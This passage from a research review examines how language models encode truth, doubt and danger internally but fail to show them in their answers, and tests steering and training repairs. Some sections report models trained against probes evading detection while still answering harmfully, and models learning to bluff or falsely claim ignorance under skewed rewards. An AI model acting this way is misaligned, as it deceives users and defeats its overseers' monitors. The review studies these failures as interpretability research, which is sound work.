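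Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared how well hidden states and the question itself predict a model's response. He asked three small models 784 questions and tried to predict, just before each answer began, whether it would be correct and, among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. His baselines used only features of the question, such as its words, subject area, the year it mentioned and its expected difficulty.

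The probe's accuracy on refusals beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. Its lead on correctness in Qwen was only 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Kazei points out that refusing is something the model does, so its hidden states must encode the refusal by the time it begins to write. Correctness depends on the world, so a model needn't represent it.

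In Qwen, the signal of a coming refusal corresponded mainly to the opening words of refusals, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and not to an unexpressed doubt. Steering towards refusal made nearly all of the wrong answers in a test begin this way, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Steering away from refusal mostly replaced refusals with wrong answers, while Qwen's correct answers stayed correct. Steering therefore controlled how a reply began but had little effect on whether the model could produce the fact.

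Llama 3.2 3B was the exception. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, its correctness probe beat the question-text baselines by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training included refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal. Yet Carmichael found that a Llama model of the same size had lost the signal he was measuring. Both results can be right, because predicting the next word of an encyclopedia and answering a question correctly are different tasks, and Kazei didn't control for output confidence.

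### Why the results differ

*Inside-Out* found that hidden states beat the model's outputs by 40%, while on knowledge tests Armstrong and colleagues found that hidden states beat cloze scoring but not lettered options. Much of this difference may come from how the outputs were tested. *Inside-Out* scored each candidate answer separately, while lettered options let the model compare the candidates before it chooses. Lettered options are therefore a better test of what a model's output can reveal with some help, but they don't resemble ordinary use, because a person who asks for the capital of Australia doesn't offer "Canberra" as one of four choices.

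Including answers in the prompt can also inflate a probe's score. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six benchmarks for detecting false answers and found that four put both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUC of 0.98 without using a language model. The same comparison reached 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which is one reason to be cautious about the success of detecting false answers from hidden states on that benchmark.

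Two benchmarks didn't have this flaw. On the one with general questions, most of the 22 detection methods were near chance, but Azaria and Mitchell's probe and a newer one averaged AUCs of about 0.88 across 12 models. The other tested whether answers were faithful to supplied documents, and every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. A true statement can lack support in a document, so a signal of truth or recall wouldn't necessarily help with that task. On both benchmarks, the models were also probably processing answers written by other systems, since each benchmark came with its own labelled answers.

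Larger models often express more of what they encode. The gap between probe and output narrowed with size in the logic test and the questions about rare names. But some internal signals remain in large models. The general-question benchmark included models with up to 72 billion parameters, and in *Masked by Consensus*, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters still had a small advantage from its own states on two of three factual sets. A model's family can matter more than its size. In Kazei's comparison on PopQA, more than doubling the size of Qwen3 raised the probe's lead by 1.4 points, while switching from the larger Qwen to the smaller Llama raised it by 19 points.

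## What happens when the internal signal is fed back into the answer

A probe that tracks truth can't show why the model's answer fails to reflect it, but interventions can test some of the possible reasons. If the signal is poorly connected to the output, strengthening the connection should correct the answer, while changing the reward should help if training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Shifting attention heads towards truth

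In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to feed the internal signal back into the model's answers. Using LLaMA-7B and the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, they trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

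They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each head, they found the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. At every token the model wrote, they added

α × σ × direction

to the head's output, where σ is the usual spread of the outputs along that direction and α sets the strength. They settled on α = 15.

With this change, the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Stronger shifts produced more of those replies, and beyond a certain strength the score fell.

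The gain depended on the direction of the shift. On LLaMA-7B, the shift raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a shift in a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. Using the probes' weights as directions gave 34.8%, so the direction that best detects truth may not be the best one for improving the answer. *ChainSearch* (2026) makes the same point about directions that predict whether a chain of reasoning will succeed.

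But the improvement may not come mainly from the model using facts it already encoded. Alpaca's accuracy at ranking a true answer first among several options rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. For LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than the shift (49.5% against 43.5%). Both methods may work partly by pushing the model toward the kind of answer that scores well on TruthfulQA, such as one that contradicts a popular belief.

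### Realigning knowledge with prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, adjusted the hidden state differently for each question. They fitted two probes to the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model will choose. Each probe gives every option a score.

Suppose the knowledge probe scores "Canberra" 2 and "Sydney" 1, while the prediction probe scores them 0.5 and 3. The method makes the smallest change to the hidden state that turns the prediction probe's scores into 2 and 1. It can also amplify the knowledge probe's scores first. The table gives accuracy when the researchers applied the method in six layers.

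| Multiple-choice test | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Knowledge probe | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% → 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% → 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Age stereotypes (BBQ) | 59.9% → 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% → 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Algorithmic puzzles | 45.1% → 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% → 53.6% | 55.4% |
| School mathematics | 32.6% → 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% → 49.2% | 50.3% |

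The stereotype questions come close to testing whether a model has doubts it doesn't express, because the right answer to about half of them is "undetermined". On the age questions and a similar set about religion, Llama chose that option 13 to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probe chose it 38 to 51% of the time. Some of the probe's advantage may come from its training labels, which show how often "undetermined" is right.

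On three tests of science and medical knowledge, by contrast, the probe's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the model's for both models, which left almost no gap to close. When the options are in the prompt, the models' answers already reflect nearly all the factual knowledge that this kind of probe can detect. Misaligned directions therefore don't explain why a model can't recall a fact without options.

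The success with Llama also does not show that misalignment caused its errors. The method writes the probe's answer into the part of the hidden state that predicts the output, so it should help whenever later layers use that part and the probe is right more often than the model. In Qwen, it closed only a quarter of the gap on TruthfulQA.

The directions also transferred poorly between most datasets, so there is no sign that one adjustment could fix the problem everywhere. When Qwen wrote answers without being given options, a one-layer version still raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.6% to 90.7%.

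### Missed dangers in patient messages

The most discouraging results come from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a danger that required action. Qwen 2.5 7B's replies flagged only 65 of these (45.1%), but a probe on its hidden states separated dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%.

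Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs, but they get it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which measures something different. The AUROC is the chance that a dangerous case scores above a harmless one, regardless of the cutoff. The detection rate depends on one particular cutoff and ignores the harmless cases. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly, while the replies, which also raised 40 false alarms, classified 70% correctly, a gap of about 26 points.

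Even this gap exists partly because the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and so missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%.

Some of the rest could be explained by a threshold for recommending urgent action that is too high in Qwen. To test this, researchers could ask for a yes or no, record the margin between the two answers for each case and calculate that margin's AUROC. Basu and colleagues instead tracked the ranks of tokens such as "911" and "ambulance" at the end of the prompt. These tokens ranked low even for cases that Qwen went on to flag, which isn't surprising, because few replies begin with such words. Their low rank therefore doesn't rule out a threshold problem.

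Some of the probe's success may also come from differences in writing style. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Calling every physician-written case dangerous and every patient message harmless would be right 80% of the time. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, where a model has done little processing beyond the words. Testing the probe on only the physician-written cases would give a better idea of what it detects about danger.

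### What each correction fixed and broke

The researchers tried four kinds of correction, one on Steerling-8B and the others on Qwen. Steerling-8B computes its answers partly through 33,732 labelled concepts, which a user can turn up or down. In Qwen, the researchers held 20 features associated with danger at the levels typical of cases it had flagged. They also subtracted the average hidden state for dangerous cases Qwen had missed from the average for those it had flagged, and added the difference at layer 22 or 23. The table shows how many dangerous cases each correction fixed or broke.

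| Change | Missed dangers fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: danger concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: danger concepts set to a high level seen in detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: danger features held at typical or double strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 shift, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
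| Qwen: layer 22 shift, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 shift, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 shift, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

In Steerling, changing the danger concepts worked no better than disturbing the model at random. Almost all of its concepts were close to inactive in every case, so they probably contributed little to the answers. Holding Qwen's danger features at set levels changed no verdicts. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated, but the change may also have been too small or targeted the wrong features.

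The strongest shift did better, raising Qwen's detections from 65 to 80. Random directions didn't produce such a gain at lower strengths, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test one at strength 10. These counts also leave out the 256 harmless cases. A change that simply made Qwen more willing to flag danger would also catch dangers it had missed, but it would cause more false alarms, so it would only move the threshold.

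Both shifts used the difference between dangers that Qwen flagged and dangers it missed, rather than the probe's own direction. The layer 23 shift only partly overlapped with the difference between dangerous and harmless cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50). The experiments therefore leave open whether the danger signal itself could drive the answer. Basu and colleagues suggest the simpler option of using the probe to alert a person when the model may have missed something.

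*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also reports that steering failed to correct medical errors. The probe's confidence about a case was uncorrelated with how much steering helped (−0.002). About 88% of the signal overlapped with processing the model needed for the task, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Here too, the signal was useful for something other than correcting answers, in this case deciding when the model should abstain.

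### Connecting doubt to words

A clear internal signal of doubt isn't always enough to make a model admit that it may be wrong, even though this should be easier than making it correct its answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction in the hidden states separated invented names from real ones perfectly (AUC 1.000) from layer 5 onwards. Steering the models along this direction either barely changed their behaviour or made them fabricate more. The study attributes this to a mechanism that copies the name from the question into the output and overwhelms the signal of doubt.

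A different direction, which controls refusals, did change the behaviour but detected invented names only weakly. The two directions were nearly unrelated in all four models tested (1 to 9 billion parameters), and they were already separate before instruction tuning. This fits the view that detecting an unfamiliar name and declining to answer involve separate parts of a model. However, Brzezinka's familiarity direction did control refusals in Gemma-4-12B, so the separation may depend on the model or on how researchers find the direction.

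*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports more success from changing how much doubt the model's wording expresses. A single direction in the model's internal representations controls this, and it is only moderately correlated with the model's actual uncertainty about the meaning of its answer. Adjusting that direction reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30% in relative terms. The weak connection between uncertainty and wording therefore probably explains some unexpressed doubt, and an intervention can strengthen it without teaching the model new facts.

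Training can build the connection between the internal signal and the answer into the model's weights. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measures how much probability a model gives to its answers to a set of training questions. It then trains the model to say "I'm not sure" where that probability was low and to keep its own answer otherwise. The method doesn't require correct answers, yet it was competitive with training on a labelled dataset.

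*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after reasoning. An analysis of the hidden states suggests that the signal already existed and that training mainly improved the late step of turning it into words. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that models trained to abstain may decline questions they could answer, or continue to hallucinate.

### Rewards computed from hidden states

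A probe can also supply the reward during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check the claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. They trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely.

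The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. But this figure depends on probes that keep running after training and on choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections. It has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself.
- 35 points came from placing corrections in the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate.
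- 13 points came from the corrections resolving the flagged claims.

With the same monitor but no training, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31%. Feeding the signal in from outside therefore had a much larger effect than training alone had on the model's unaided answers.

The probes also captured information that Gemma's written ratings did not. When Prasad and colleagues used each to choose among 256 proposed corrections, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often.

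The side effects were small. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't improved by saying less. Its score on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. Repeated corrections occasionally made the text break down. The monitor still missed 44% of the false claims. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any systematic mistakes in its verdicts would affect both.

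### Whether the probe survives training

A model trained against a probe may learn to produce hidden states that score well on the probe while its behaviour stays the same. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by always computing the reward from the original model's hidden states, which training couldn't change. After training, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the original's.

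*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took the riskier approach of adjusting the model's hidden states to improve the probe's score. In experiments on harmful requests, a fixed probe soon stopped detecting anything wrong, yet the models still gave harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common.

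Training Qwen3-14B against dishonesty with updated probes raised its honesty score on prompts that press a model to contradict its stated beliefs. The score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Newly fitted probes could still detect dishonesty after training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The honest answers were coherent. Among models trained against harmfulness, however, one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and others often produced broken text.

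*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the two methods affected their probes differently. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the original probe stayed largely reliable unless training directly adjusted the hidden states to change the probe's score. With such training, the original probe could become much less accurate, though a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept in most settings.

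A surviving probe is useful only if it detects the truth. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examined a detector's response to one example in detail and found that the detector mostly followed the truth but also relied on misleading cues.

### Changing the reward without a probe

*Honesty Is a Race* tests the incentive explanation by changing only what each answer earns. In its main task, a model must say whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the model can bluff by claiming that it does, which always earns b. Or it can try to show that it doesn't, which earns r if a program accepts the demonstration. If demonstrations succeed with probability p, honesty pays better on average when

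p × r / b > 1

With p = 0.77 and b = 1, r must therefore be above about 1.30. The study tested this rule in seven conditions covering logic, code and mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsed, but most runs well below it did. In the mathematics task the safe answer was "I don't know", so collapse there meant falsely claiming ignorance. Rewarding one verdict too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, two code models labelled about half of all correct programs faulty.

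The truth signal that survived in the collapsed logic models had also shifted, moving most of the invalid arguments past the original probe's cutoff. A bad reward had produced something like a misplaced threshold. The same error can therefore be correctly explained both by an incentive, which describes how it arose in training, and by a threshold, which describes how it occurs in the model.

### What a repair can prove

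If feeding the internal signal back into a model corrects its answer, that is weak evidence about why the model failed to use the signal. Writing a probe's answer into the hidden state could help a model that never learned to use the signal or one whose post-training suppressed it. Training a model to voice its doubt changes both its incentive to do so and the connection between the signal and its output, so success can't show which of the two caused the failure.

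Failed steering is also weak evidence against a missing connection, because researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, direction or strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) points out that a layer can contain information in a form that later layers must transform before it affects the output. Steering at that layer is then unlikely to work.

The most informative repairs add almost nothing from outside the model. In the logic test, researchers moved a single threshold, and in the arithmetic test, they copied a late result to an earlier layer. Both repairs worked, which supports the threshold view and the view that a check runs too soon.

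Experiments that change the reward for abstaining show that incentives can create or remove unexpressed doubt, but not that incentives created it in any particular released model. Similarly, steering a model away from creativity removes some errors, but this doesn't show that fiction in the training data caused them.

Most of these repairs can't supply an answer that the model never produces, so they don't test whether the question fails to retrieve a stored fact. Rewording the question, adding a hint or training the model to recall facts tests this more directly.

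The evidence for any proposed cause would be stronger if researchers could produce the errors as well as remove them. They could weaken the suspected connection in a model that answers correctly and check whether the same errors appear while a probe still detects the right answer. Restoring the connection should then remove those errors without making the model more cautious on other questions.
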